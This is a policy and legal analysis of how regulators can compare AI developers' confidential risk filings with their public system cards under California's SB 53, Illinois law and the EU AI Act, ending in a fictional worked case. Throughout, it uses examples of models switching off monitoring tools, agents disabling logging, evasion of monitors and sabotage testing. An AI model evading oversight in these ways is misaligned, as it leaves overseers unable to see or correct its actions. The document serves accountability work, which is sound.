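People still have to check what the software finds. In the same report, Anthropic described using a model to search contractors' conversations for harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests. An agency could sort flagged claims similarly, but it should also read a random sample of the pairs that the software did not flag, to learn how often the software misses a conflict.

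Some judgements need a specialist. A program can detect that the filing lists twelve failures and the card lists three, but someone who knows the tests may see that the developer counted failed attempts in the filing and failed tasks in the card. A specialist also has to decide whether an omission would reassure a reader and whether the missing fact matters.

### Asking the developer to explain

The SEC has already questioned companies about differences between two of their documents. Many companies wrote far more about climate change in their voluntary sustainability reports than in the filings that securities law required. In September 2021, SEC staff published a sample letter to companies on the subject. In the first of its nine sample comments, the staff ask what consideration the company gave to providing the same kind of information in its SEC filings.

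This question does not accuse the company of anything. Many companies answered that the extra information was not material to investors. Staff often wrote again to ask for the figures or reasoning behind that answer. The SEC publishes this correspondence after a review ends, so other companies could see which explanations its staff had accepted.

The SEC's staff were comparing two public documents, and the voluntary one was fuller. With AI developers the fuller document will often be the confidential one, so Cal OES could not publish its correspondence as freely. It could still publish a sample letter of its own, which would warn every developer to expect the question. A letter to one developer might read:

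A regulator could write to the developer, "In your summary of 31 March, you described a task in which the model switched off the monitoring tool. In your system card of 14 April, you stated that monitoring ran throughout your tests. Which model versions and tests does each statement cover? When did you learn about the task? What did you consider when you decided what to publish?"

The agency should not suggest an explanation in its letter, because the developer could adopt it. If the developer answers that the two statements cover different versions, the agency should ask for the test records that show this.

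SB 53 does not expressly let Cal OES compel an answer. A developer might decline to answer, but a false answer about catastrophic risk would probably break the ban on false statements. The AI Office can send a formal request under Article 91, with the threat of a fine.

To interpret a developer's count of incidents, a regulator needs to know what the developer reviewed. Representative Greg Casar demanded information from Anthropic in August 2026 about its security incidents and thought its answers incomplete. In a follow-up letter published by his office, he asked what period, models and kinds of test were covered by the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed. He also asked whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones.

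The agency should keep each of the developer's answers with the two statements it concerns, note whether the developer supplied evidence, and compare the next filing with this record. Suppose the developer explained in April that only an internal version could switch off the tool, but its July filing describes the released version doing the same. The agency can then question the April explanation as well as the card.

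### Who holds the filings and who can sue

In California, Cal OES receives the filings, but only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Cal OES is best placed to notice a discrepancy, so it has to pass what it finds to the Attorney General. Section 22757.13(e), in AGORA's copy of the Act, lets either office send reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before sending a report, the office must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

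The quarterly summaries of internal use are not on that list. Under subdivision (b)(2), Cal OES must also limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". A developer could argue that the legislature deliberately kept the summaries inside Cal OES, since it named two other kinds of document that the office may pass on and left out the summaries.

The Attorney General can reply that subdivision (b)(2) does not reserve access for Cal OES's own personnel, and that a lawyer investigating a false summary has a specific need to read it. The Attorney General can also seek a penalty when a developer fails to transmit a compliant summary, and could hardly judge whether a summary complies without seeing it. California's public-records law already lets one agency show another a confidential document without losing the exemption, if the recipient agrees to keep it confidential.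 The argument for sharing seems stronger, but the Act does not settle the point. The two offices would do well to agree on a written procedure in advance. If Cal OES does not share the summary, the Attorney General could demand a copy from the developer.

Discrepancies are easier to find in Illinois. Under the Act published by the Illinois General Assembly, incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The quarterly summaries go only to the agency, but the Act orders both offices to limit access to internal-use reports, which suggests that the Attorney General can sometimes have them. Both offices also receive the redacted audit report, but neither can check the redactions against its own files.

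In the European Union, the AI Office receives the filings and is part of the Commission, which imposes the fines, so a case can begin without one agency having to get documents from another. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential, but it lets them exchange information with each other and with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. It is unclear whether an arrangement with a single American state would qualify, so California should not count on seeing a Model Report.

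| | California | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives regular risk filings | Cal OES | Emergency management agency | AI Office |
| Receives incident reports | Cal OES | Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Receives audit reports | No audit required | Agency and Attorney General, redacted | No equivalent state audit report |
| Brings the case | Attorney General | Attorney General | Commission |
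| Express permission to pass on risk filings | None | None | Between authorities, subject to confidentiality |

### Tobacco and energy

Comparing a company's confidential filing with its public system card will not reveal a fact that the company kept out of both. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws on the histories of consumer products and energy to argue that governments should use industry's expertise but verify its safety claims independently. California's governor requested the report, and the legislature cited it in SB 53.

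In January 1954, American tobacco companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers that they did not believe their products injured health. A year earlier, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had surveyed the research for his employer and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963, the general counsel of another company, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. The company considered giving its nicotine research to the committee preparing the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, but decided against it. As late as 1994, seven tobacco executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

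Outsiders learned of the memo that year, after a paralegal had copied thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents. No agency could have found the contradiction by comparing filings, because the company had never filed the research. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a worrying email between two engineers may not count as an assessment, and a company that avoids assessing the risk has nothing to summarise.

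ExxonMobil's history shows that a comparison can also reveal discrepancies without secret filings. In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared 187 of the company's documents on climate change. Roughly four-fifths of the research papers and internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, but only 12% of the newspaper advertorials did, and most expressed doubt. Many of the research papers had appeared in scientific journals, so anyone could have compared them with the advertorials much earlier.

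ExxonMobil objected that many of the advertorials came from Mobil before the 1999 merger, while Exxon's scientists had done most of the research. The researchers later analysed the two companies separately and still found that each had misled the public. An agency should still record who made each claim, especially when one AI developer has bought another.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know of a fact that the developer left out of both documents. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who helped write the March summary and then reads a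 false claim in the April card could report the violation without showing that anyone was in danger. The developer may not retaliate against the engineer or use a contract to prevent the report.

The person who edited the system card might not be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected violations to the government.

The Act does not list Cal OES as a recipient of whistleblower reports, so a tip about a false card would probably reach the Attorney General, while Cal OES holds the summary that could confirm it. Subdivision (e) clearly allows the Attorney General to send a whistleblower's report to an appropriate state agency, so Cal OES could receive the tip and check it against the summary. The two offices would have to take care not to expose the employee, since only a few people may know what the developer filed.

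Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. A warning that a system card contradicts a filing should therefore reach the board in time for the company to correct the card.

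Illinois lets employees report to its emergency management agency as well as to the Attorney General. Its public-records exemption covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. This looks like a drafting error, and the legislature should fix it before someone files a records request for an employee's report. Since August 2026, the EU's general Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office also has an online tool for anonymous reports.

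### Auditors

The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 can read unredacted documents, so they will be better placed than the state to compare accounts. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These rules protect secrets but make comparing hundreds of claims slow.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must describe any "material deviations" from the Act's requirements, including the ban on false statements. The developer redacts the report before the state receives it, so the Attorney General should closely read the developer's descriptions of the redactions, especially any redactions beside a finding about the system card.

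### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic has tried voluntary outside review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangerous capabilities of AI models. In 2025 it gave METR the full and redacted versions of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and asked METR and an internal team whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

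METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions on four points:

- what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much;
- whether the stated reasons were sound;
- whether Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance between its interests and the public's;
- whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text, so readers knew nothing else had been removed. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added some information about the redacted evidence on differences between its models. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on, such as the system card. Regulators could usefully ask the same question.

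The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6 and was more critical of the details. Anthropic had removed five passages. It labelled four of them "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR thought the label on the fifth, "public safety reasons", should also mention operational security. It also said Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. Even so, METR concluded that publishing the five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

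A favourable review of this kind does not establish that a redaction is lawful. Anthropic removed commercially sensitive text if it thought the public benefit was too small to justify publishing it. SB 53 sets a narrower test, allowing redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets. If Anthropic had published the report to comply with SB 53, it would have had trouble using trade secrets to defend the redacted passage that contained no intellectual property.

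METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and learned things that were not in the unredacted report. One answer concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without attracting attention. Anthropic had presented the model's score in its system card as roughly the best the model could do, but it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported.

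This is a real discrepancy between a private account and a system card, though the private account went to a reviewer, not a regulator. The published score made the model look more dangerous than it probably was, so the error was not in Anthropic's favor. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors. The public learned of the problem from METR's review. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each fact it shared privately, so its approval of the five redactions does not cover facts that Anthropic left out.

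A reviewer may also need to check changes made to a document after first assessing it. After reviewing one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR wrote an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both versions of its review, explained how they differed, and promised a further review if Anthropic's published revisions materially affected its opinion.

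Such reviews depend on the developer's consent. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it did not design the multi-company pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore cannot assume that a company missing from the report refused to take part, or that one included in it disclosed everything important.

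### When a comparison finds nothing

A regulator comparing the two documents may find no discrepancy because the filing is too short. SB 53 does not set a minimum length or level of detail for the quarterly summaries. If a developer writes only that it "assessed internal-use risks and found them acceptable", the agency has almost nothing to compare with the system card. The agency can ask for more, but the developer may reply that the Act requires only a summary.

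Agencies also need people who understand the tests. Cal OES mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and it competes with AI companies for specialists. Volume is unlikely to be the main problem, because if six developers each filed four summaries a year, the office would receive only 24. *Trust but Verify* calls on California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Cal OES.

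Errors are hardest to find when a developer makes them in both documents. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not work on the platforms contractors used to rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. The Next Web reports that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs, so Anthropic's usual review could not catch the problem. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report without considering these platforms. It had marked a redacted appendix in the report's table of contents, but even a reader with the full text could not have learned of a gap that the company had not found. Any confidential filing based on the same knowledge would have agreed with the public report.

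Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and said that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. An agency can find such problems only if someone tests the safeguards directly. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. Later that year, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered weaknesses that were new to the testers. A regulator could ask each developer whether its next filing and system card take these weaknesses into account.

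## Proving and penalising a discrepancy when one document is secret

A confidential filing is often the best evidence that a system card is false. Take the developer that told Cal OES in a summary on 31 March that its model had switched off a monitoring tool, then claimed in its card of 14 April that monitoring ran throughout the tests. If the California Attorney General sues over the card, the state's lawyers will want to show a judge the summary, and the developer will probably object that it is confidential.

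### Using a confidential filing in court

That objection should fail in California. SB 53's exemption from the California Public Records Act lets Cal OES refuse requests from the public. It does not keep the filings out of court, and the Public Records Act preserves litigants' rights to obtain evidence.

When legislatures want to keep a document out of court, they usually say so in the statute. Federal law bars people who sue for damages after a plane crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report. California shields the records of hospital committees that review doctors' work. SB 53 has no such clause. The hearsay rule, which excludes many statements made outside court, doesn't help the developer either, because courts admit a party's own statements against that party.

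The developer could also claim trade secret privilege over the summary, but California does not allow that privilege where it would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. A separate privilege covers official information that an agency receives in confidence. That privilege belongs to the agency, so the developer cannot use it to block the state's own evidence.

A court has several ways to use a document without publishing it:

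| Tool | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investigative subpoena | The Attorney General gets documents from the developer before suing | Officials may disclose private business information only in limited settings, such as court |
| Protective order | The parties exchange documents under rules about who may read them | It does not by itself keep a document out of the public court file |
| Private review by the judge | The judge reads a document alone to settle a dispute about secrecy | The judge has no outside expert to explain a technical passage |
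| Sealing order | The court keeps a document or passage out of its public file | The judge must normally find that secrecy outweighs public access, and seal no more than necessary |

The California Attorney General used an investigative subpoena to question OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents. Subpoenaing the developer avoids the dispute over whether Cal OES may share its quarterly summaries.

California's sealing rules do not apply to records that the law requires to be kept confidential. A developer might argue that its summaries fall under this exception because SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict access to them. But that requirement does not mention courts, so a judge may well apply the ordinary test and seal only the sensitive passages. The state could then publish its complaint with those passages blacked out. A trial is harder to keep private, so the developer may prefer to settle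 before a witness describes the March episode in open court.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, as well as the effective conduct of investigations and of criminal and administrative proceedings. The duty to protect proceedings would make little sense if the authorities could not use the information they collect, so the Commission can rely on a Model Report when it accuses the developer that wrote it. Confidentiality becomes a difficulty later, when the Commission has to remove the secrets from the decision it publishes.

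### When the public document is false

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes how investors used regulatory records against Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. The full account came out only after California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit.

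In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan allowed key parts of the investors' suit to proceed. The judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found that the discrepancies supported the allegations that the statements were false and that Cruise had intended to deceive or had been reckless. A judge at that stage assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling shows only that such discrepancies can allow a case to proceed.

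The judge also found that Cruise's description of its cars as "fully driverless" was not actionable, because investors would have understood it to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. "Level 4 autonomy", however, has a published engineering definition, so the judge could measure Cruise's statements against it. SB 53 similarly defines "critical safety incident", so a regulator can check an AI developer's claim of "no critical safety incidents" in its card against that definition. The regulator should also ask whether ordinary readers would take the claim to mean that nothing had gone wrong.

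A filing proves that the company had the information, but not necessarily that the people who wrote the card did. The state can look in drafts, approval emails and reports to the board for evidence that they had it too. Connecticut has recently added to those records by requiring large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymised internal reports about catastrophic risk, according to Pao and colleagues.

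### When the filing is false

If the developer admits the episode in its card but denies it to the regulator, customers have the truth and the agency does not. The state bans on false statements probably cover this. Pao and colleagues read New York's Act as expressly prohibiting false reports to the regulator. Several other laws punish lying to an authority:

| Law | Who received the false statement | State of mind | Consequence |
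|---|---|---|---|
| State AI bans | Cal OES and its counterparts | No intent required; good-faith exception | Civil penalty |
| California Penal Code section 115 | A public office in California | Knowledge | Up to three years in prison |
| New York Penal Law sections 175.30 and 175.35 | A public office in New York | Knowledge; also intent to defraud for the more serious offence | Up to four years in prison |
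| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | A federal body | Knowing and wilful | Up to five years in prison, in most cases |
| 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Anyone, if the false record concerns a federal matter | Knowing, with intent to obstruct or influence | Up to 20 years in prison |
| EU AI Act, Article 101(1)(b) | European Commission | Intent or negligence | Fine |

The Californian crime covers a false "instrument", and it is unclear whether a risk summary is one.

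Section 1001 of Title 18 is the general federal law against lying to the government, whether or not the speaker is under oath. The statement must be material, meaning capable of influencing the federal body's decision, even if officials never believed it. The section also covers hiding a material fact by a trick or scheme. It applies to dealings with the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and federal scientists who test models by agreement with developers. It also covers congressional investigations, but only those under the authority of a committee or another body of Congress, so a false reply to one representative's letter might fall outside it.

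A lie to Cal OES does not normally violate section 1001, because Cal OES is a state agency. But SB 53, in AGORA's copy, lets Cal OES designate a federal incident-reporting scheme that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that opted into such a scheme could send its incident reports to a federal agency instead, and a deliberate lie in one of them would then be a federal crime.

In November 2024, Cruise also admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors charged it under section 1519 and agreed to drop the charge if Cruise met its obligations for three years.

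### When both accounts are defensible opinions

Many statements about AI risk are judgements. A developer might tell Cal OES that its monitoring "needs significant improvement" and tell customers that it is "adequate for this release". Both statements can be true, so neither disproves the other.

A health-care case shows how hard it is to prove an opinion false. The US government accused AseraCare, a hospice company, of claiming payment for patients who were not terminally ill. The government's medical expert disagreed with AseraCare's doctors about the same records, and a jury found claims for 104 of 123 patients false. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that a reasonable disagreement between doctors was not enough to prove a claim false. The government's expert had changed his mind about some patients, and nobody suggested that either of his opinions was a lie. Another federal appeals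 court rejected this approach in 2020, so the law is not uniform.

The AseraCare court said the government could still win by showing that a doctor did not hold the stated opinion, had not looked at the records, or had reached a view that no reasonable doctor could hold. A regulator could look for similar evidence against an AI developer. If, on the same day and the same evidence, the developer's safety team told Cal OES that the monitor "cannot be relied on" and its executives publicly called it "reliable", the company would struggle to explain how it sincerely held both opinions. If the disagreement was only between "adequate" and "in need of improvement", the agency would do better to ask for clearer wording than to sue.

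### Choosing a remedy

A private correction is usually enough if only the regulator has false information. SB 53 lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more, and the Act does not stop a developer from replacing a faulty quarterly summary. If the system card is wrong, a private correction leaves customers misinformed, so the developer should publish a dated correction where it published the card.

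A developer may refuse to correct its system card. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, so an Attorney General who wants to compel a correction would have to seek a court order under another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law. In 1977 a federal appeals court upheld a corrective order against Warner-Lambert, which had falsely advertised for decades that its mouthwash Listerine helped to prevent colds. The order required the next $10 million or so of Listerine advertising to state that Listerine does not help to prevent colds. The court removed the words "contrary to prior advertising" from the required statement because the correction worked without them. An order about a system card should likewise correct the false belief without humiliating the developer.

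A penalty makes more sense for a developer that knew the claim was false or kept repeating it. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is better for a fault that will probably recur. If one team writes the filings and another writes the cards without seeing the filings, a judge could order the developer to compare the documents before each release, which would probably prevent more false statements than a fine.

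### Whether an agency can warn the public itself

A lawsuit can take years, and many customers will have used the model by then. An announcement by Cal OES that the card was wrong would be quicker, but SB 53 does not expressly authorize one. The duty to restrict access to quarterly summaries almost certainly prevents Cal OES from publishing or quoting one. A bare warning that "the published account of this model's monitoring is incomplete" would be easier to defend, although the developer could object that it reveals the substance of the filing.

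The state could also have to compensate a company for disclosing its trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe such compensation if it had promised to keep the secrets confidential. xAI makes a related argument against California's separate law on training data, according to Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act*.

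The AI Office has a firmer legal basis because, under Article 78, the confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and duties in "the dissemination of warnings". The article does not specify how detailed a warning may be.

California could borrow a procedure from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which receives confidential reports of dangerous products from their makers. Before publicly naming a manufacturer, the Commission must normally notify the company, let it comment, and take reasonable steps to check the facts. It can act faster when public safety requires it. It must publicly retract any information that turns out to be wrong. In April 2021 the Commission warned parents about a Peloton treadmill after a child's death. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but recalled the treadmill less than three weeks later and apologised for its first response.

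### First Amendment limits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits both what a state can make a developer say and what it can punish the developer for saying. When a law compels speech, the outcome often depends on how strictly the court reviews it. Courts are fairly lenient towards laws that require businesses to state plain facts about their products. They apply intermediate scrutiny to most other rules on commercial speech, so the law must directly advance a substantial public interest. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and to interfere with speech as little as possible.

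California has lost two cases over compelled reports. One concerned Assembly Bill 587, which required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined six categories of content. The law also penalised companies for misrepresenting their moderation standards, according to RCFP's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). In Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, reversed a lower court's refusal to block the reporting rules. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports would express the companies' beliefs about disputed kinds of speech. It suggested that the state could instead ask whether a company moderated certain categories, without making it define them publicly, according to *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) on Eric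 Goldman's blog.

The other case, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), matters more for confidential filings. The California law at issue, quoted in the opinion on FindLaw, required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children. California argued that the reports were not compelled speech because they were confidential. The court disagreed, according to Business2Community. Goldman, a law professor, predicted in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) that the decision would threaten other laws that require risk assessments, including those on AI.

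A Ninth Circuit decision of 9 November 2026 could mean that some of SB 53's disclosure requirements are constitutional and others are not. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups challenged two Californian climate laws. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts about the business that matter to investors. It held that compulsory reports on climate-related financial risk were probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that those reports require predictions about an uncertain future and value judgements about a politically contested subject. The decision was preliminary, and either side could seek a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court, according to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026).

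Incident reports under SB 53 and the test results in a transparency report resemble the emissions figures, since they describe things that have already happened. An assessment of whether a model might someday escape control looks more like a climate-risk report. The quarterly summaries may be the most vulnerable documents because they contain such assessments and are harder to call commercial speech, since no customer reads them.

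California has good replies. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise assessments made under a framework it wrote itself, whereas the climate law prescribed the framework. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. The court in *Sanchez* suggested voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative, but the legislature found in SB 53 that developers' voluntary reporting had not been consistent or sufficient. The state would need evidence for that finding. One of its arguments in *Sanchez* failed because the record did not show that companies routinely misled people when they discussed climate change.

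xAI's challenge to the training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, is also before the Ninth Circuit. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the disclosures help the public decide whether to use one model or another. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*.

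Punishing false statements is usually easier to justify than compelling true ones. Most claims in a system card are probably commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect when it is false or misleading. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a false statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. A penalty for an honest but careless mistake in an executive's essay on the future of AI could be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the essay may not be commercial speech.

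A developer that thinks a filing duty is unconstitutional should challenge it openly rather than file a false statement. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a union officer who had lied about his Communist affiliations in a required affidavit, holding that it did not matter whether the government had the right to demand the affidavit. SB 53 is also severable, so its ban on false statements could survive even if a court struck down the requirement to file quarterly summaries.

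### Three possible reforms

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting frauds at companies such as Enron. Under section 302, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report, stating that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it is not materially false or misleading. They must also certify that they maintain and evaluate controls that bring important information to their attention.

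A similar AI certificate could state that a named officer had compared the system card with the confidential filings and knew of nothing that made the card misleading. This would make it harder for a company to blame a discrepancy on two teams that never spoke. The certificate would also need to cover controls, because an officer could otherwise sign honestly by learning as little as possible. California considered something close to this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, according to the digest on LegiPlex.

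Reconciliation would be more useful to someone comparing the two accounts. Companies often advertise profit figures that leave out certain costs. Under the SEC's Regulation G, a company that publishes such a figure must also give the closest standard accounting figure and show how it got from one to the other. A developer could do the same with detection rates. In this invented example, it reports 98% in its system card and 70% to Cal OES:

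| Tests | Forbidden actions | Caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer use, reported in the card | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Deliberate evasion, left out of the card | 300 | 70 | 23% |
| All tests, reported in the filing | 800 | 560 | 70% |

The published and confidential figures are both correct, but the reconciliation table shows the 23% that explains the gap. AI has no equivalent of standard accounting rules, so the developer would have to define each test. The table could stay in the confidential filing if it contained sensitive results.

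A duty to update a system card that was written honestly but later proves wrong would fill the largest gap in SB 53. Listed companies must report certain events to investors within four business days. For a cyberattack, the period starts when the company decides that the attack is material, and the US Attorney General can allow a delay for national security or public safety. An AI law could set a similar deadline for correcting a card, for as long as the developer offers the model. The duty should cover only facts that would change a reader's view of the risk, or important corrections would get lost among trivial ones.

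California should start with the updating and reconciliation requirements. Both mainly involve facts, so they should survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than a requirement to certify that a model is safe. New York's office may be able to introduce them by rule, while California would probably need a new law.

### Whether using filings makes them less frank

The strongest argument against using filings as evidence is that developers will write less in them. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, which depends on engineers' doubts reaching the state. If a developer expects a prosecutor to use its summary as evidence, its lawyers may change "the model repeatedly evaded our monitor" to "we identified areas for improvement". The vaguer wording might be lawful, and the developer might also assess fewer risks to have less to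 report.

Aviation regulators take seriously the danger that punishment will discourage people from reporting mistakes. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use the reports to punish them. This protection has encouraged many people to admit mistakes that no inspector would have found.

But the aviation scheme relies on voluntary reports from individuals and excludes accidents and crimes, whereas SB 53 requires reports from companies. A pilot also has no product to advertise with an account that contradicts the report. Frankness can help a developer, too, because a filing that records honest uncertainty supports the good-faith exception. Even if the filing had immunity, an investigator could still subpoena the test logs to establish the facts.

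None of this removes the incentive to write vaguely in both documents. A sensible compromise would be to bar the state from using a frank filing to penalise the developer for the episode it describes, but let the state use the filing to prove that the developer lied about the episode elsewhere. The state could then use the developer's March report of its disabled monitoring tool against it only if the developer misled the public in April. The state would have to give up some cases over unsafe conduct, so the compromise should not cover incidents that injure people or deliberate breaches of the developer's own framework.

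## A worked case: five discrepancies and how to correct them

Tarnwick AI is a fictional company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, which makes it a large frontier developer. Its shares trade in New York. On 16 March 2027 it released a model with a system card. On 14 May it sent a confidential filing to Cal OES and sent the same text to the EU's AI Office in reply to a formal request. Everything in the filing is true.

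All three state bans on false statements are in force by March 2027, so they all apply to the card.

| Subject | Confidential filing, 14 May | System card, 16 March | Kind of discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | "Agents switched off logging in 6 of 400 internal runs before March." | "We observed no circumvention of oversight." | Flat contradiction |
| Outside testing | "The outside testers had three days and told us that this was too short." | "Outside testers raised no serious concern." | Undeclared omission |
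| Biological tests | "The model stayed below our danger threshold in all 14 tests. The annex lists the materials and steps." | "The model stayed below our danger threshold in biological tests. We have withheld details for public-safety reasons." | Declared redaction |
| Loss of control | "On 20 April we raised our estimate of the risk that the model escapes our control from low to moderate." | "We rate the risk that the model escapes our control as low." | Different date |
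| Cyberattacks | "The internal version, which has no safeguards, completed 31 of 50 attack tasks." | "The released model completed 1 of 50 attack tasks." | Different model version |

### The six runs without logging

Tarnwick's engineers recorded the six runs in an internal ticket on 26 February, 18 days before the release. The sentence in the card is not limited to formal tests, so a reader would conclude that no agent had interfered with oversight anywhere. This weakens any argument the company might make that the card excluded the six runs because they were ordinary internal work. The word "observed" does not help the company either, because its engineers had observed the interference.

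| Law | Likely result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| State bans | Violation in all three states | Engineers knew about the runs before the release |
| EU AI Act, Article 101(1)(b) | No fine | The AI Office received the true figure |
| California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | Deceptive practice | Tarnwick gave customers the claim without any limit |
| Rule 10b-5 | Possible investor claim | Whether the people who approved the card knew about the ticket or recklessly ignored it |

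Tarnwick would struggle to argue that the sentence is unrelated to catastrophic risk. The California Legislature requires a framework to cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and the card's wording is almost the same.

Six runs in 400 is only 1.5%, but the figure still matters because nobody can be sure what an agent did while logging was off. The true number may also be higher, since the missing logs are the records that would normally reveal such a run.

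If the engineers had first found the runs in April, the original sentence would probably not have broken the state bans, though Tarnwick should still have corrected it.

The six runs might also have required an incident report if the agents used deception and the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. In that case, Tarnwick's report to Cal OES was due by 13 March, and the May filing was two months late.

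Tarnwick could have written:

> In 6 of 400 internal runs before March 2027, agents switched off logging. We found these runs through other records and may have missed some. We have withheld the method because it could help someone disable similar logging.

The number of runs would not help an attacker, but the method might.

### Three days of outside testing

The card's sentence about outside testers is true only if "serious concern" means a concern about the model. In an email on 12 March, the testers raised a concern about the test itself. A customer who read only the card would assume that the testers had enough time to find a serious problem.

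The sentence is therefore a half-truth, and it probably violates all three state bans. The testers' complaint is the deciding fact, because leaving out the length of the test would have mattered much less if they had considered three days plenty.

SB 53 creates a second problem because a large developer's transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and three days is a plain measure of that extent. California could argue that the report is incomplete, and Tarnwick could not rely on the good-faith exception, which applies only to statements. Tarnwick's best reply would be that the Act sets no standard for how detailed the summary must be.

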